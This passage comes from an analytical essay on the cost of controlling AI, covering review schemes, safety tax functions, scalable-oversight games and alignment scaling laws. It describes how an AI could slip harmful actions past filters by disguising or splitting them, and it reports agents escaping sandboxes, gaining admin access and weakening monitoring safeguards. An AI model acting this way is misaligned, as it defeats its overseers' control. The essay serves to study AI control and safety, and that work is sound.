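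The economic argument is the more serious problem for human control. Most of the choices that Gwern thinks would make an AI more intelligent happen inside a computer, such as where to direct attention or which examples to train on. The battery company can let its AI make thousands of these choices and still require approval before the AI buys chemicals or starts a laboratory test. The AI would be an agent in Gwern's sense and would get most of the gain in intelligence, but it would still have to wait for people before acting outside the computer.

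Customers have since moved in the direction Gwern predicted. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active users of Codex, an OpenAI product that edits files and runs commands, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Inside OpenAI, Codex largely replaced ChatGPT for work. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

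More than 10% of users also managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. Somebody who supervises three agents can't watch each one closely. But the data measure how people delegate work, not how carefully they check it. The researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors studying the company's own product.

### Drexler's case for bounded services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that superhuman ability could come from a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task, instead of a single agent with its own goals. One service might design a component, another test the design and a third look for dangers in it. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep improving without any one system being in charge.

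Drexler divides human involvement in research into participation, guidance and monitoring. Participation means taking part in the work, for example by approving each experiment, and it can delay the research. Guidance means setting objectives and judging results. Monitoring means watching what the systems do, what they can do and what resources they use, so that people can step in if something looks dangerous. Guidance and monitoring can both happen outside the research cycle, so in Drexler's view they don't have to slow it down.

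At the battery company, the head of research could tell the AI to work on fast charging, and a security team could watch its purchases and computing use. Nobody would need to approve each simulation. The two-hour review in the table is participation, and on Drexler's account the company could drop it without giving up control.

Drexler also thinks competition gives leaders little reason to hand their most important decisions to AI. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person in a hurry can choose among them quickly. When engineers design something for people to use, finding out what those people want is part of the job, so human involvement improves the product.

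This is a good reply to the claim that humans must approve everything or lose control, but it has two weaknesses. First, Drexler applies the no-delay argument only to basic AI research, such as work on algorithms and training methods. He expects many products that affect the world directly to need extensive human involvement. Second, he expects that basic research can be kept separate from the outside world. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents this way before they broke into Hugging Face. Better isolation might have held them, but a monitor who relies on isolation has to notice quickly when it fails.

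*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post from more than four years after the report, accepts much of the report's picture but criticises it for neglecting foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many different jobs. A service whose model was trained from scratch only to design a battery component might have no knowledge of hacking. A service built on a foundation model probably does have that knowledge, even if its job never requires it, so it is limited mainly by the permissions and instructions people give it. Those are easier to get around than a lack of knowledge.

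### Do human reviewers improve the work?

Human checks could save as much time as they take if people catch enough mistakes. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that compared humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and yielded 370 such comparisons.

On average, the human-AI teams beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results spread. They fell short of whichever did better alone, the human or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). An organisation that cared only about the quality of the work would therefore, on average, have done better to use the stronger partner alone.

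Results depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When humans were better than the AI, adding the AI raised performance 0.46 standard deviations above that of humans alone. When the AI was better, adding humans lowered performance 0.54 standard deviations below that of the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study in which people got advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time. When classifying photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, four points below the AI. People who know a subject well are probably better at telling when to overrule the AI.

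The type of task also mattered. Teams lost 0.27 standard deviations on decisions, where they chose from a fixed set of options. They gained 0.19 on creative tasks, such as writing, though that gain could be due to chance. The loss on decisions is the relevant result for oversight, because approving or rejecting an AI's work is a decision, and a human had the final say in more than 95% of the systems studied.

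A later paper, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyses the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and argues for less pessimism. It finds that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Human–AI teams did somewhat better in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with better team performance when participants also got this feedback, and worse performance when they didn't. The paper calls the evidence tentative because few of the original experiments deliberately varied feedback.

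Medicine provides a clearer success. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined doctors with AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models made different kinds of mistakes, which tended to cancel out. The study suggests a company can get more from people by combining their independent judgement with the AI's than by showing a single reviewer the AI's answer and asking for approval.

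None of these experiments measured how well people do a safety reviewer's main job, which is to prevent disasters. A reviewer who wrongly rejects twenty good battery designs but also stops one that would have caused a fire might lower the average quality of the decisions and still save the company. The experiments counted ordinary errors, and the AI systems in them weren't trying to deceive their human partners.

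### What happened in chess

Chess players have tried human-computer teams for longer than people in almost any other field. In advanced chess, a person and a chess program play together against another such pair. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to the program but still added a lot by choosing among its suggestions.

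Around 2007 this began to reverse. Games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, which the opposing program could exploit. Since then people have mostly prepared the openings before the game and let the machine play.

In roughly a decade, a chess program's human partner went from being the main player to being a source of errors. The program only had to be good enough that most human corrections made things worse. But chess players already agree on what counts as winning, so nobody has to decide it. In a company, people still have to choose between a cheaper battery and a safer one, and that choice isn't a task the AI could do better. The chess record is strong evidence against people correcting a superior system's individual moves, but only weak evidence against people setting its aims.

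### How much research still passes through people

OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help.

| Time the task would take a person | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely by task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing code for running finished models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the rise may not be due to better agents alone.

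In October, then, agents either failed or needed a person on 54% of the shorter tasks. Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the resulting speedup. If all tasks are equally long, agents do 46% of them instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job takes 54% as long, which makes it 1.85 times as fast. If agents do only 23% of the tasks, as in March, the job is 1.3 times as fast. Real gains could be larger, because a researcher may help a stuck agent with a few minutes' advice. They could also be smaller, because the figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents.

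An earlier OpenAI post of the same name, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal part of the agents' output. People still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying in November that "humans are still central to AI development".

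Much of this human involvement helps the agents rather than overseeing them. A less controlled company that sent its researchers home would lose output because its agents would get stuck, so for now the careful company loses little speed to such a rival by keeping people involved. In July, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, still judged people decisively better than AI at working reliably over long tasks and at knowing the limits of their own knowledge. As agents need less help, more of the careful company's human involvement will serve only as a safety measure, and keeping it will slow the company relative to less controlled rivals.

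Researchers at OpenAI already have little time to check what their agents do. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, though before June they had run for less time in total than people worked. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output for each human day, but the company measured running time, not results. Even researchers who only supervised could have spent just about two and a half hours on each agent workday, and they also had their own work to do.

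### When there is no time to ask

A slow decision costs most businesses money, but in war it can lead to defeat. If a missile will arrive in ninety seconds and an officer needs three minutes to approve the defence, the approval will come too late, however good the officer's judgement is. Drexler accepts that such pressures favour direct AI control of fast tactical actions, including missile defence.

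People can still set rules in advance for when a weapon may fire, so that the machine only has to apply them quickly. Drexler points out that American nuclear strategy took years to plan but allows for an overwhelming response within minutes. The danger lies in situations that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee. Drexler expects that surprises will rarely demand an entirely new strategy at superhuman speed, but that seems less certain if both sides have AI systems looking for moves the other hasn't planned for.

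Armed forces may also gradually remove people from decisions without choosing to. Gwern reports signs that the pressure of operations was leading American drone crews to approve decisions without really checking them. By 2019, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could audit only after the event, which may help improve later weapons but can't undo a strike.

### Checking only what is dangerous

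Outside such emergencies, a company can cut the delay by checking less. Most actions, such as renaming a file or drafting a summary, can't do much harm, though the claim that careful developers will lose usually assumes that control slows everything the AI does. If a fraction *f* of actions gets extra checking that makes each take *m* times as long as normal, the average time per action is 1 + *f*(*m* − 1) times the original. Making one action in a thousand take a hundred times as long adds only about 10% to the total. Doing the same to one action in a hundred nearly doubles it, so the time saved depends on how few actions the company treats as dangerous.

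Selective review saves time in the same way. If the two-hour reviewer reads only the riskiest 1% of the project, the review takes 72 seconds, and the slowdown at thousandfold speed falls from 21 to 1.2. If the reviewer reads that 1% ten times as carefully, the slowdown is 3. Anthropic's newest filters against misuse already work this way, with a first check that takes little compute.

Somebody still has to pick out the dangerous actions. Suppose the battery AI takes a million actions a day, a hundred of them dangerous, and an automatic filter catches 95% of those. Five dangerous actions a day get through. An AI working against its operators could get more past the filter by disguising a harmful action as a routine one or splitting it into steps that each look harmless.

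It is safer to require a person's approval for certain kinds of dangerous action. Companies do this with money by letting only a few employees make payments from the company's account, so everyone else has to ask one of them. The battery AI could run any simulation but would need a person's approval to send instructions to the laboratory, spend more than a set amount or start a copy of itself. These rules apply however risky a particular request looks, so the AI can't avoid them by disguising the request. It would have to find a way around the restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did when they got online from their sandboxes, or persuade the person who gives approval.

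### Checking afterwards

A company can also let the AI keep working while people review what it has already done. Computer processors similarly predict which instructions will come next, start them early, and discard the results if the prediction was wrong.

If the company can throw work away, the AI can keep working during review, which slows it far less than waiting for approval. Suppose the AI from the earlier example, which finishes a project every six minutes, has enough reviewers to read twenty projects at once. Whenever they reject one, the AI discards everything it has done since and starts again from that point, which loses about two hours. On average, the work takes about 1.2 times as long as it would without review if reviewers reject 1% of projects, and about 2.1 times as long if they reject 5%. If the AI waited for approval every time, the work would take 21 times as long.

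That calculation works only if nothing leaves the computer before the review is finished. In two hours, an AI a thousand times faster than a person does 2,000 hours of human work, about a year of full-time work. If it was sending emails, placing orders or attacking other computers during that time, deleting its work wouldn't undo the effects. In August 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern finds this unsurprising, since no firm in that business could stay profitable with many human checks, and without them it was hard to understand the fault and step in before the losses mounted.

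A company could let its AI keep working while people check its designs, calculations and drafts, and make it wait for approval only before actions that affect the outside world. The company would still be slower than a careless rival in a business such as trading, where almost every action is irreversible, but in battery research the gap could be small.

### Letting AI systems do the checking

The remaining option is to have other AI systems do routine review instead of people. If the reviewing AI speeds up as much as the AI it checks, the review takes *r*/*s* hours instead of *r*, and the slowdown is 1 + *r*/*w*. For the battery project, the slowdown is 1.02 at every speed. The reviewing AI also needs computing, but OpenAI's 20% estimate for monitoring its agents suggests that the cost would be affordable.

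Drexler favours using AI systems to criticise the plans of other systems of comparable ability, watch their actions and raise the alarm. A system would then ask people for advice only when it expected them to be concerned and wasn't sure whether they would approve. He argues that the reviewers need not collude with the systems they review, because collusion among AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt.

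The reviewers' reliability then matters more than their speed. Suppose each of two reviewers misses one fault in a hundred. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss a fault only once in 10,000 cases. If they are copies of the same model, they may miss the same faults, in which case the second adds nothing. The medical study's mixed groups of doctors and models did well because doctors and models made different mistakes, which is a reason to use models from different developers and keep some human reviewers.

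The AI systems under review may also be able to change the AI that reviews them. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to an incident report the company published in October. Monitoring systems are software, and companies increasingly have agents write their software. A company that relies on AI reviewers therefore needs to restrict changes to the reviewers' code.

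People can test AI reviewers by inspecting a random sample of their decisions, which takes little time and delays nothing. Suppose a reviewer approves 100,000 pieces of work and is wrong about one in a thousand. Inspectors who look at 1% of the approvals have a 63% chance of finding at least one mistake, and after a few more rounds they would almost certainly know that the reviewer was careless. Sampling is much weaker against rare sabotage. If the reviewer lets through a single harmful act and otherwise behaves perfectly, the same inspection has a 1% chance of including that act, and the inspectors would still have to recognise it as harmful.

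## Does the cost of control grow as AI becomes more capable?

AI reviewers keep oversight fast only while they can judge the work they review. If each generation of AI is harder to judge than the last, careful developers will have to spend more and more on reviewers, testing and safety research. The third premise of the argument, that the cost does not shrink as AI improves, would then be true. Results from today's models are mixed, and none covers an AI smarter than the people overseeing it. For that case we have only arguments, and a useful first step is to draw the cost as a curve.

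### Safety tax functions

In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) considers how much the developers of any dangerous technology must invest in safety at each level of capability. Some problems need solving only once. Once builders had learned to use fire-resistant materials, for example, they could use them in far larger buildings with little extra investment. On a graph of required safety investment against capability, the line for such a problem rises until someone finds the solution, then stays flat. For other problems, such as computer security, the line keeps rising because advances in computing keep giving attackers new ways in.

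Many problems mix the two. Individual security holes can often be fixed completely, but new ones keep appearing. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they make every message slightly longer.

Cotton-Barratt compares safety with capability by measuring what developers have put into each so far, for example in dollars or months of researchers' time. The safety tax is the ratio of safety investment to capability investment, and a safety tax function shows how that ratio changes with capability. If a safety problem takes a one-time $20 billion to solve, the tax is 20% when developers have spent $100 billion on capability, but only 2% when they have spent $1 trillion. If the safety spending needed instead grows in proportion to capability spending, the tax stays the same.

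The figures in this table are invented. The last column shows how much more developers must spend on safety for each dollar they add to capability spending from one row to the next.

| Capability spending so far | Safety spending needed so far | Safety tax | Safety spending per added dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | 1% | |
| $10 billion | $500 million | 5% | 5 cents |
| $100 billion | $50 billion | 50% | 55 cents |
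| $1 trillion | $100 billion | 10% | 6 cents |
| $10 trillion | $500 billion | 5% | 4 cents |

The tax starts low, peaks at 50% and then falls towards a long-run level. Cotton-Barratt expects most dangerous technologies to follow roughly this curve. A technology that can't do much needs little safety work, and a mature one, with nothing important left to discover about it, needs only routine precautions. In between, developers need both precautions and research to find out which precautions work. There could be no peak if safety research finished before efficiency research.

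He guesses that the height of the peak matters most. If the tax never exceeds 0.1%, developers should find it fairly easy to pay, but if safety ever needs a thousand times as much investment as capability, they will need very serious coordination. A sudden peak is also harder to deal with than a gradual one. If $45 billion of the safety spending in the table became necessary during the last $10 billion of capability spending before the peak, developers would have to spend $4.50 on safety for every dollar on capability during that stretch, although the tax on everything spent so far would still be 50%. A short peak may be easier to bear than a long one, and the long-run level of the tax matters because competitors have time to take advantage of whoever keeps paying it.

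No amount of safety spending removes all risk, so there is a separate curve for each level of risk people will accept. For a well-understood technology, the curves lie close together. For AI they may be far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. A developer that accepts a 10% tax could get near-certain safety or very little safety.

The curves show how much developers need to invest in safety, but a reckless developer can invest nothing and take the risk. At the peak, therefore, a careful developer gives up the most relative to a reckless one, and recklessness is most likely to end badly.

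### Where the peak might be

In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues that the safety tax is low for early human-level AI, peaks at mild to moderate superintelligence, and is lower again for strong superintelligence. He counts only the safety work needed to prevent an existential catastrophe, and says he isn't very confident in the picture.

He thinks the tax would be low at the start because an AI about as good as people at research and strategy would find it hard to take over. It would struggle to build an independent base of power. If it worked through criminals, it would have to compete with other criminals who were using AI for their own ends. It couldn't easily set up a leading laboratory in secret, because that takes a lot of computing power and a large organisation. It could try to steer an existing laboratory from inside, but the staff would be looking for this and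 could shut it down.

The incidents of 2026 partly support this. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, which suggests staff were not looking as hard as Cotton-Barratt assumed. But people found and stopped the agents, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. Ordinary accidents already cost companies money and may justify much more safety work than the risk of extinction alone would at this stage.

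The peak comes in the middle partly because AI will automate some kinds of research before others. Suppose developers need one unit of safety work for every ten units of capability work. While people do all the work, developers spend 10 cents on safety for each dollar they spend on capability. If AI then makes capability researchers ten times as productive but safety researchers only twice as productive, each dollar of capability spending requires 50 cents of safety spending. If those gains were reversed, 2 cents would be enough.

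Cotton-Barratt thinks such gaps are most likely during mild to moderate superintelligence. Before then, people automate each field at human speed, so no field can get very far ahead. Later, AI will probably be able to speed up any kind of research, and the balance will depend on how people allocate computing power. In between, AI might be superhuman in one field and still mediocre in another. A gap could favour safety as easily as capability, but the chance that capability gets far ahead is enough to make the period dangerous.

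### Would later systems be safe by construction?

The claim that the cost of control falls after its peak is the weakest part of this account. Cotton-Barratt reasons that there must be some way to structure a mind so that it does a lot of useful, safe thinking. The first such minds may need heavy oversight. With more research, developers should learn to recognise unsafe thinking and what prompts it, and eventually to build minds that think safely by design and need little checking.

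This makes it plausible that safe minds can exist, but it is little evidence of how capable they would be. A careful developer needs a safe mind that can keep up with the best unsafe one at a similar cost, and every possible safe mind might be somewhat slower. Developers also have to recognize a safe mind when they find one. A mind that is safe by construction and a mind that is very good at appearing safe could give the same answers in every test. To tell them apart, people would need a theory that lets them judge the design itself. Developing that theory might take a lot of work, but they would only have to do it once.

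An AI that needs no oversight is aligned rather than controlled, and its owners save money by no longer checking what it does. If they still want to inspect its work and approve its most important decisions, they have to keep paying for that, however well it behaves. The cost of alignment could therefore fall close to zero while the cost of control stayed the same.

His better reason for expecting the tax to fall is that people and AI systems will have had practice. Moderately superintelligent systems would be dangerous enough that their developers would have to learn how to align them, and those systems could help work out a general theory of alignment before stronger ones arrived. New kinds of AI might make some of the methods obsolete, but probably not all.

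This depends on AI being good at safety research. Will Aldred, replying to Cotton-Barratt, put the chance that a superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default at only 30 or 40%, even if it was trying to do what its users wanted. Philosophy may have fewer clear answers than any other subject, and Aldred pointed out that OpenAI's newest model at the time, o1, was much better than its predecessor at subjects with clear right answers, such as chemistry, but not at those without them, such as free-form writing.

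Cotton-Barratt replied that safety research doesn't need competence at every philosophical question. It needs good reasoning about questions that have factual answers nobody can yet test, such as whether people would be horrified by what an AI did if they understood it. Developers could select for this skill with practice problems whose answers they know and the AI doesn't. This seems a reasonable way to build systems that do what their users want, but it assumes that skill on practice problems carries over to real ones. He didn't claim that this method would make an AI safe to put in charge of the world.

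### A trade-off that never quite disappears

Even with excellent control methods, the owner of an AI can almost always get more out of it by accepting more risk. The battery company could test its AI for two weeks instead of four, or let it carry out plans that no manager understands. It could also give the AI unrestricted internet access, more money and more computers, or tell it to ignore the customs and minor laws that get in its way.

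Some safety testing makes a product better, because it finds faults that customers would dislike. But past the amount that is best for the product, further testing uses time, staff and computers that could have gone into the next model. Most of the gains from safety described earlier, such as those from InstructGPT and from removing reward hacking, come before that point.

Every way of controlling AI involves a trade-off, so a trade-off alone is no reason to give up on an approach. An approach is hopeless if an unsafe AI can do things that a safe one can't do with any amount of resources, and the safe one is also too weak to help with safety research. Otherwise, its prospects depend on how much capability people have to give up. More people will accept a 0.1% loss than an 80% one, even if authorities enforce both requirements equally well. It also helps if outsiders can check a developer's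 settings, because a law or treaty can then require safe ones.

This is a strong argument that the cost of control never reaches zero, which supports a weak version of the second premise, though it doesn't show that the cost grows. A more capable AI could do more with unrestricted internet access, so denying it that access would sacrifice more. But the restricted AI would improve too, and the gap between it and an unrestricted AI could shrink as a share of what either produces.

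### Why the cost might grow

One reason to expect the cost of control to grow is that overseers may fall further behind the systems they judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist a deceptive opponent. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers to a question and must pick the right one. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

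They measured differences in general ability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage should win about ten games out of eleven. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger than the original overseer. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which the overseer checks a slightly stronger model, which then helps to check a stronger one still. Even with the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were low:

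| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Success generally fell further as the gap widened. Debate had the highest success rate, 51.7%, only because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

These are simple games, and the researchers told the models to deceive. An AI that can talk its way out of a fictional company might be unable to do the same in a real one. The hidden faults were also simpler than those real attackers use, and often obvious to people. Still, the estimates suggest how control could hold a developer back if its overseers fall behind the systems they check. A developer that can't accept a 10% success rate has to keep that gap small, either by paying for stronger overseers it can trust or by leaving its best system unused until it has them. If trusted overseers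 improve as fast as the systems, the gap stays the same and the cost of control needn't rise.

Another reason is that capability research is easier to score, which makes it easier to automate. An AI looking for a faster way to train models can try a thousand ideas and keep whichever does best on a benchmark. An AI looking for a way to make models honest can't rely on a score like this, because a method that teaches a model to fool the test may score as well as one that makes it honest. Cotton-Barratt suspects that this advantage is temporary. Once an AI understands a subject deeply enough, people could use its judgement in place of a simple score, or it could design better scores for safety. Until then, capability research could advance faster than safety research.

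Finally, old alignment methods may stop working. The training behind InstructGPT relied on people ranking a model's answers. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* warns that this method will fail once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate, and that developers will then need AI systems to help evaluate them. For example, raters who can't judge two designs for a chemical plant may prefer the one with the more persuasive explanation, which would train the model to persuade. A developer that reaches this point has to build new tools before it can safely release its next model, so the cost of control may jump after seeming to fall for several generations.

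### Why the cost might shrink

Some safety costs, such as most of what OpenAI spent on aligning InstructGPT, hardly depend on the size of the model. If such work costs $10 million, it adds 10% to the cost of a model that takes $100 million to develop and 1% to that of a $1 billion model. But companies may spend more on aligning a more expensive model because they have more at stake. Running costs also grow with use. If monitoring takes 20% as much computing as the agents being monitored, a company with ten times as many agents pays ten times as much for monitoring.

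AI can also do the safety research, and Leike thought a 1,000% tax would be affordable in that case. Suppose a company's model costs $1 billion to develop, and an unaligned AI could do the alignment work with $10 million of computing, or 1% of that. A 1,000% tax for using an aligned AI would add $100 million, bringing the work to $110 million, or 11%. The company can afford this because the work was such a small part of the total before the tax, and because no competitor is selling the same research for less.

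Leike adds an important condition. The next generation's performance tax mustn't be much higher than this one's, or the taxes will compound from generation to generation. Suppose that alignment work before tax stays at 1% of development cost but the tax doubles each time:

| Generation | Tax on the alignment work | Cost of the work, as a share of development cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000% | 11% |
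| 2 | 2,000% | 21% |
| 3 | 4,000% | 41% |
| 4 | 8,000% | 81% |
| 5 | 16,000% | 161% |

By the fifth generation, aligning the model costs more than developing it. If the tax had stayed at 1,000%, the company would still be paying 11%. The example therefore can't show whether the cost grows, because that depends on how the tax changes, which the two sides dispute.

The outlook is better if one alignment solution would work for every later system, because humanity would have to pay for its discovery only once, as with fire-resistant materials. If people could raise $500 billion in time and an aligned AI would need $50 billion to find the solution, using a cheaper unaligned AI would save money without changing the outcome. Leike thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable in this case. Delay is more dangerous, since capability may advance faster than alignment and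 force people to slow or pause AI development, which would be very hard to coordinate.

### Measurements across model sizes

Early measurements suggested that models stop losing ability from being trained to be helpful and harmless as they grow larger. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) found that this training made small models less capable and large models more capable, but the large models improved only when the prompt contained no worked examples. With examples, they did equally well with and without the training.

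That last result suggests that the training helped by teaching the model what the user wants, which a few examples can also show a raw model. Once the raw model had examples, the training no longer gave the large models an advantage, though it still didn't make them worse. By contrast, the small loss that Askell and colleagues found on Lambada didn't depend much on model size. The 2022 finding is useful as history, but its largest model had 52 billion weights and did short tasks that people could easily check. It can't be used to estimate how much performance would be lost by controlling an agent that works alone for days, let alone a superintelligence.

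In a more recent paper, *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) goes further and calls the alignment tax an artefact of ignoring a model's width, meaning roughly how many numbers it uses to represent each token. Amin compared 63 raw models from 16 families. Among eight models from the Pythia family, larger models scored higher on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, but lower on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to popular misconceptions. The correlation between the two scores was −0.989. In larger models from several other families, the two scores rose together. When Amin divided the scores by width, the correlation became positive in all five families tested this way.

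Dividing by width can by itself create such a correlation, as Amin acknowledges. Suppose a small model scores 30 on reasoning and 40 on truthfulness, and a model ten times as wide scores 60 and 35. Reasoning rose while truthfulness fell, but dividing the wider model's scores by ten gives 6 and 3.5, so both now seem to have fallen together. The paper has some independent evidence that width matters, though it comes from one intervention in one small model. Replacing the final layer of a Pythia model with one billion weights with a wider layer made the model's internal representations of reasoning and truthfulness more alike.

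More importantly, this isn't what most researchers mean by the alignment tax. The models had received no safety training, so the paper doesn't compare a model before and after it. As a small model gets better at predicting web pages, it may simply get better at repeating their mistakes. The comparison of leading models uses a programming test and a science test, neither of which measures safety. Amin also found that the link between reasoning and truthfulness weakened again in models with 30 to 72 billion weights, which is a good reason not to extend the trend to larger ones. It is more believable that training data can matter as much as size, since some model families trained on carefully selected text showed no conflict at any size.

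*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measures the effort it takes to bring models of different sizes up to the same safety target, which is more relevant to the argument. The paper assumes that this effort is proportional to *N*^α, where *N* is model size. If the safety budget grows in proportion to *N*, the effort takes up a shrinking share of that budget when α is below 1 and a growing share when α is above 1. Most of the results come from models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. The result on attacks comes from Pythia models trained to classify text.

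| Problem to correct | α | Effort for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.9 times as much |
| Risky dispositions that the model states | 0.48 | 3 times as much |
| Weakness against attacks | 0.60 | 4 times as much |
| Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear | 0.89 | 8 times as much |

All four figures are below 1, which suggests that safety takes relatively less effort as models grow, though the figure for sycophancy is too uncertain to rule out the opposite. But for false answers and risky dispositions, the effort grew faster among the larger models, at a rate approaching 1.

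Canale also proves that fits on small models will underestimate later growth if the total effort is a sum of several such terms. In an invented example, one problem initially needs 100 units of effort, which grows with α = 0.5, and another initially needs 1 unit, which grows with α = 1.5. The safety budget starts at 1,000 units and grows in proportion to the model.

| Size of the model | Effort on the slow-growing problem | Effort on the fast-growing problem | Share of the budget |
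|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 10% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 100% |

A researcher who tested only the two smallest models would conclude that the effort needed for control falls quickly as models grow, because the problem that eventually takes up all of that effort is only 1% of it at the start.

Hidden problems may not show up in such measurements. Canale planted a backdoor in the models, a harmful behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Training removed it within 128 to 256 examples when the trainers knew the trigger, but it survived safety training at four of the five model sizes when they didn't. Finding a fault that an AI is hiding could take far more resources than correcting a known one, and controlling a superintelligence depends on both.

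Results on misuse also vary with the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights on pairs of better and worse answers. With the standard version of this training, larger models gave more harmful answers. When the researchers presented the examples in planned stages, models of every size gave harmful answers to 2 to 8% of unfamiliar requests. The researchers ran each experiment only once. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and safety, though larger models were easier to attack in most open-source families. These results make it unlikely that every kind of safety follows the same trend as models grow, even among current models.

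### Whether safety work can keep up

If capability advances faster than safety research, a careful developer has to wait between model generations for safety research to catch up. Recent evidence suggests that capability progress is speeding up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied research at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

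The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

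Researchers' work may have sped up much more than progress in the models they build. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates by how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Models improve partly because companies use more computing to train them and partly because researchers find better methods. If better methods account for the whole acceleration, researchers must be finding them two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experimental computing matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same computing, doubling output then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Because good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra estimates roughly ten times the labour, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally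 reported a factor of about twelve.

Safety researchers can use the same AI systems, so a faster pace doesn't automatically leave them behind. But much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, the kind of work where Cotton-Barratt expected capability research to gain an early advantage. By Amdahl's law, if more than half of a safety project's time is spent on human judgement that AI can't speed up, AI can't double the project's pace.

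Companies already show signs of struggling to recognise how fast AI is advancing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

If safety research fell behind capability research, a careful developer would have to delay its models. Suppose each new generation needs a year of safety research. If building a generation also takes a year, the developer can do both at once and lose no time. If capability research doubles its pace and safety research doesn't, the next generation is ready after six months and the developer has to hold it for another six. At four times the old pace, it is ready after three months and the developer has to hold it for nine. The amount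 of safety work is the same in all three cases, but the careful developer falls further behind a rival that doesn't wait.

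## Can a controlled AI copy whatever an uncontrolled rival does?

A developer that waits for safety research falls behind a reckless rival in capability, but it may still have far more money, computers and allies. Suppose people with controlled AI hold 99% of the world's resources and an uncontrolled AI holds the other 1%. The uncontrolled AI's chance of catching up depends largely on whether it can increase its share in some way that the larger side can't match. Nobody has observed such a contest, so both sides of the debate rely on argument, a little of it mathematical.

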